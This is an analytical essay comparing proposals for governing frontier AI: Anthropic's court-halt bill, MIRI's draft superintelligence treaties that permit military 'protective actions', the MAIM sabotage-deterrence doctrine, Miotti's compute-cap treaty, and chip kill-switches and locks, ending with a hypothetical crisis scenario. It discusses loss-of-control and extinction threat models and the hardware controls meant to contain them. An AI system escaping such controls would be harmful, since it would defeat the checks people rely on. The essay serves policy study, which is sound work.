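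This worry has a precedent. In 1980 American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep a plastic rival out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and won by four votes. They argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. A jury later found that they had broken antitrust law, and the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity in 1988.

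A slowdown would benefit the leading AI companies only if it also bound their rivals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. If the leaders stopped for six months and the others kept going at the same speed, the leaders would fall behind. The pause would also add little to safety, because others would soon have built equally capable models. So both the leaders' commercial interests and concern for safety favor rules that bind everyone. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety concerns were "very genuinely held" even though commercial interests also mattered.

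Asking who could check a joint decision is therefore more useful than guessing at motives. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a White House accord that calls for external auditors and regular meetings on industry standards. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Evaluators could establish whether a model failed a test, which would help expose both mistaken and invented alarms, although a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

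Anthropic has also proposed a law that would give the final decision to judges. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, federal judges in Washington could halt a model only at the Commerce Department's request. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

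This is prior approval with a high threshold. Despite the headline, the threshold can be met without any deaths, but the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met it, since Amodei himself described the economic damage as minimal. Truthout also reports that AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries. Charging the companies a compulsory fee and letting the government choose the evaluators would reduce this conflict of interest.

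All these checks would be American. If the developer and its rivals in country A agreed that a system was safe enough for work on it to resume, the governments of B, C and D would have no say and might not even see the test results. If an auditor had to report failed tests to other governments, D could at least warn its hospitals.

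## Draft treaties on superintelligence: force without prior approval

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has drafted two treaties that would let a member state bomb a data centre in another country without asking any international body first. The member would need credible evidence that someone there was trying to build superintelligence, which the drafts define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

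MIRI believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's governance team revised the draft that November as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both versions would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 of hardware) into monitored facilities. MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and the September draft adds that its authors are not well-versed in international law.

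### What would permit an attack

Article XII is nearly the same in both drafts. It lets any member take *protective actions* against a state or group, inside or outside the treaty, that is working towards superintelligence or imminently intends to. These actions include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Members should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but not in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A government that believed a dangerous training run had begun could nearly always claim that exception.

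Under the drafts' definitions, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The limit of 10^24 operations is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, a model that anyone can download. An attacker would therefore need credible evidence only of a fairly ordinary training run, not of a machine that could destroy humanity. MIRI set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, which is a reasonable argument for banning such runs but a much weaker one for bombing them.

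The requirement of proportionality would hardly restrain a government that shared MIRI's fears. Suppose a strike would stop a secret project but kill 1,000 people, and that superintelligence would kill all eight billion. The strike would save lives on average if the project had more than a one in eight million chance of causing extinction. If the strike also carried a 1% risk of a nuclear war that killed a billion people, the threshold would rise to about one in 800. Both thresholds are far below the 10% risk of extinction from AI that MIRI attributes to many experts, though a single project would account for only part of that risk.

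Other clauses limit how a member may attack. It must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical", and it may not use the attack to annex territory, overthrow a government or take resources. When it attacks, or as soon as security permits, it must publish its purpose, its targets, its conditions for stopping and a promise to stop once those conditions are met. The Security Council's 2011 resolution on Libya had no stopping conditions.

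A protective action ends when the treaty organisation certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. Other members may not retaliate or impose sanctions if the action met the rules. But because the official review comes only afterwards, a member that had just lost a data centre would have to decide for itself, perhaps within hours, whether the attack had met them.

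### Who judges the attack

The main difference between the drafts is who governs the treaty.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 members: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| Voting | Mostly by simple majority, with no veto | Unanimous |
| Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations | May go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can extend this period | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
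| Reviewer of protective actions | The council, which reports to all members | The council |
| Amendments | Any member can block them | The United States and China decide |

The council examines whether each protective action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it finds fault, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions against the attacker. Neither draft provides for compensation, though Buchanan and Keohane wanted an intervening state to deposit it in advance.

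The articles on the council, inspections, disputes and protective actions contain no recusal rule, so a member may vote on its own conduct. This matters little in the September draft, because the other 14 members can outvote the attacker. In the November draft, the council could not find against the United States or China without that country's consent. Either power could also protect an ally by withholding consent, and any deadlock would favour the attacker.

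A member can also file a complaint about the misuse of protective actions, but the complaint ends up before the same council. If the attacker is one of the two powers, it could prolong its own action, because the certificate that ends an attack would presumably come from the treaty's technical body, and either power can veto that body's decisions.

A recusal rule would not fix this, because the United States and China would then each be the only judge of the other's attacks. A fair review would need other states or an independent panel.

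MIRI gave the United States and China control because no agreement would work without them, and because a small council can adapt the rules quickly. It also expects each to insist on checking the other's compliance itself, so the technical body must share all its information with both. This is realistic about power, but it means the two could widen the rules on force without any other member's consent. A member that objected could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the treaty's terms would still permit attacks on it.

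### Asking questions first

Both drafts offer peaceful ways to settle a suspicion. A member can ask another to explain itself, and the other must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days. MIRI hopes this is fast enough for members to wait for a ruling before they attack. The appendix to the November draft shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach the limit of 10^24 operations:

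| H100 chips or equivalent | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 4 months |
| 16 | 2 years |

These times assume the chips run at their full rated speed, which they rarely do. Even so, a project with 10,000 chips could pass the limit before it had to acknowledge the question. But MIRI deliberately set the limit below the level it considers dangerous. A run 100 times the limit would take the same chips almost four months, so a week spent on questions would usually do little harm.

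If the answer is unsatisfactory, the member can request a challenge inspection. Once the council approves it, the host state has 24 hours to open the site, compared with up to four and a half days under the chemical weapons rules. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The host and the accuser must both accept the inspectors, and no member has to allow more than 20 inspections a year.

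Under the November draft, the council's approval for inspections is difficult to get because the United States and China must both agree, yet a single member may send bombers on its own. If each power recognised a real threat 80% of the time, independently of the other, they would agree on only 64% of justified inspections. On the same assumptions, a majority of the September draft's 15 members would agree on more than 99%. The two powers would probably agree on fewer than 64%, since either could refuse to let inspectors into its own sites or an ally's.

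Blocking an inspection removes the best chance of exposing a false alarm and brings the worried state closer to using force. Neither draft expressly requires a state to request an inspection before it attacks. Adding that requirement would have little downside in most cases. An inspection could go ahead unless both powers voted to stop it.

The drafts also let the head of the technical body immediately change the training limit, the size of clusters that need monitoring or the boundaries of banned research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the September draft, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and then decides by majority vote. In the November draft, either power can let the change lapse and may be able to cancel it sooner through its general veto over the technical body.

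This power would be most useful after a sudden technical advance. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, or about 9% a month, a pace that gives the council time to vote. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced this requirement by a factor of about seven on its own.

Temporary powers of this kind worked reasonably well for Norway's data regulator, but in the draft treaties the training limit also determines whom members may attack. One official could lower the limit and turn a lawful training run into grounds for a strike overnight. The drafts could avoid this by giving existing projects a few days to stop.

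### The legal case for striking first

Both drafts base protective actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article requires an "armed attack", and training an AI model is not one. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. Lawyers often judge this by a standard that the United States set out after British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate. A training run may take months and may produce nothing dangerous, so using force against one would be hard to justify under this standard.

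In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. It did not condemn the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but the United States could have vetoed any resolution that did so.

MIRI argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require action in advance, because a right of self-defence that began only once a hostile superintelligence existed might be impossible to exercise. Governments have made similar arguments about nuclear weapons, but in 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded that a state with good evidence of a serious but not imminent threat should take that evidence to the Security Council.

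A new treaty cannot remove the Charter's limits. Under Article 103, a state's Charter obligations prevail over those under any other agreement. If the Security Council ordered sanctions on an attacker, members would have to impose them despite their promise not to. A treaty is also void if it conflicts with one of the most basic rules of international law, and lawyers generally count the ban on aggression among these.

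Consent is a better argument for using force between members, as it is for the African treaties on intervention. But a government under attack would surely try to withdraw its consent.

This argument fails for states that never joined. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Member states could promise each other not to object to an attack on that state, but they could not waive its rights. An attacker would still need a valid claim of self-defence or the Security Council's approval. The same probably applies to a state that has left, regardless of the drafts' terms.

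MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the November draft cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for explicitly legal military action. But Chapter VII gives the Security Council the power to authorize such action, so it is a precedent for prior approval. The November draft's other examples include Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These examples show that powerful states take such actions, but they don't show that the actions are legal.

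MIRI's reply is more political than legal. MIRI argues that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is better for the treaty to state openly when they may use force. Potential violators would then know what to expect, and the treaty could impose limits on the attacker. A published list of targets and stopping conditions would be better than a secret decision, but a written licence could encourage attacks that governments would otherwise find too hard to justify.

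### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect states to threaten such attacks even without a treaty. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under MAIM, each state would refrain from an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

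The rivals would start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. No international body would authorise or review any of it. Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium treaty would be ineffective without verification, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

MAIM is a threat rather than a standing authority, since nobody has given permission for the sabotage it involves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, suggests that a MAIM regime may arise by default. Precedents for this kind of sabotage include Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. The record is mixed, since Germany never built a bomb but North Korea did.

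A state can only sabotage a project it knows about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues assume. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but cannot detect a better training method. A government that could not tell how far ahead its rival was might attack too late or target a project that posed no threat.

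It is also unclear what would provoke an attack. Governments have not said what they would tolerate, so a state could provoke one by accident. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticises the proposal's red lines as vague and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a project. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a lead of several months might bring a massive strategic advantage, which could tempt a state that is behind to strike.

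Escalation is a further worry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race because deterrence slows both sides down. But if better security ruled out sabotage and cyberattacks, states could threaten only missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A country that protected its AI projects well against hackers might therefore make a missile attack more likely.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would remain passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. They think the right stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into workable deterrence. MIRI agrees that states will not remain passive. Its draft treaties would replace vague red lines with numerical limits and supplement espionage with inspections. But like MAIM, the treaties leave the decision to attack with the state that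 feels threatened.

### Other decision rules

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same limit of 10^24 operations but does not authorize force. Each member must prepare and regularly test a plan to stop dangerous training on its own territory. The plan could involve halting a training run just before it crosses the limit, or cutting off online access to a dangerous model. Members must report suspected projects to the UN Security Council, share evidence over a hotline between leaders, and settle disputes peacefully. They also promise to negotiate the creation of an enforcement agency later.

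Miotti's treaty would prepare governments to act quickly at home, while any forceful action abroad would still need the Security Council's approval. That requirement avoids the legal problems of MIRI's drafts, but it would let a permanent member veto action against a real threat.

The notes to the November draft discuss two ways to stop AI chips without bombs. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Or manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that the chips would stop working unless several states regularly renewed their approval. MIRI left both out because it wanted to keep deterrence to a minimum.

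With a shutdown switch, one government's mistake could permanently disable the other's chips. An expired approval does less damage because states can renew it, but any one state could cause a shutdown by refusing to renew. Suppose three states had to renew their approval every month, and each wrongly refused 1% of the time. The chance of at least one needless shutdown a year would be 30%. A majority rule would reduce that risk but make it harder for one worried state to stop a real threat.

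### A suspected project in a non-member state

Suppose country D has joined whichever of these treaties is in force, and country E has joined none of them. D's satellites show heat coming from a closed aluminium smelter in E, and the smelter is also using a lot of electricity. An engineer who has fled E says the building contains 10,000 H100 chips and that a secret training run began yesterday.

| Design | Who decides | How soon | Evidence needed | Who reviews |
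|---|---|---|---|---|
| September draft | D or any other member | At once, if it sees an emergency | "Credible" evidence, in its own judgement | 15-member council, by majority |
| November draft | D or any other member | At once, if it sees an emergency | "Credible" evidence, in its own judgement | The United States and China, unanimously |
| MAIM | Any state able to sabotage the project | As soon as it is ready | Its own intelligence | Nobody |
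| Miotti's treaty | The UN Security Council | Days or weeks, or never if there is a veto | Enough to win nine votes and avoid a veto | The Security Council itself |

As a non-member, E would not have to answer D's questions within five days or admit inspectors, but D should still ask. The engineer could be lying or mistaken, and the smelter might contain computers that mine cryptocurrency, which also use a lot of power and give off heat. If E let inspectors in, they could settle the matter in a day. If E refused, D would have lost little time and gained a better case for sanctions.

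Suppose instead that D bombs the smelter at once and the computers turn out to be harmless. A majority of the council could condemn D under the September draft, but under the November draft D would escape censure if it was an American ally and Washington protected it. E could not use either treaty's complaints procedure, because only members can file complaints. Under MAIM, E would have no procedure at all and might not know who had attacked it.

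If the project is real, Miotti's treaty carries the greatest risk of inaction, since an ally of E might hold a veto. But it is the only one of these designs that sends the case to a body with legal power over E, provided E belongs to the UN.

MIRI argues that the treaty's members could usually prevent such a crisis. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control the supply of advanced chips, while the chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for safe purposes. If a state still pursued superintelligence, members would move from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. These controls would help, but they might come too late to keep 10,000 chips out of E. MIRI estimates that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

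The number of chips also determines how long D can wait. At full speed, E's 10,000 chips would need almost four months for a training run 100 times the legal limit. That is enough time to question E, seek an inspection and put the evidence to the Security Council. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take 12 days, and with a million, just over a day. D would have less time if E had found a more efficient training method, and perhaps none if E had stolen a finished model, which it could run immediately.
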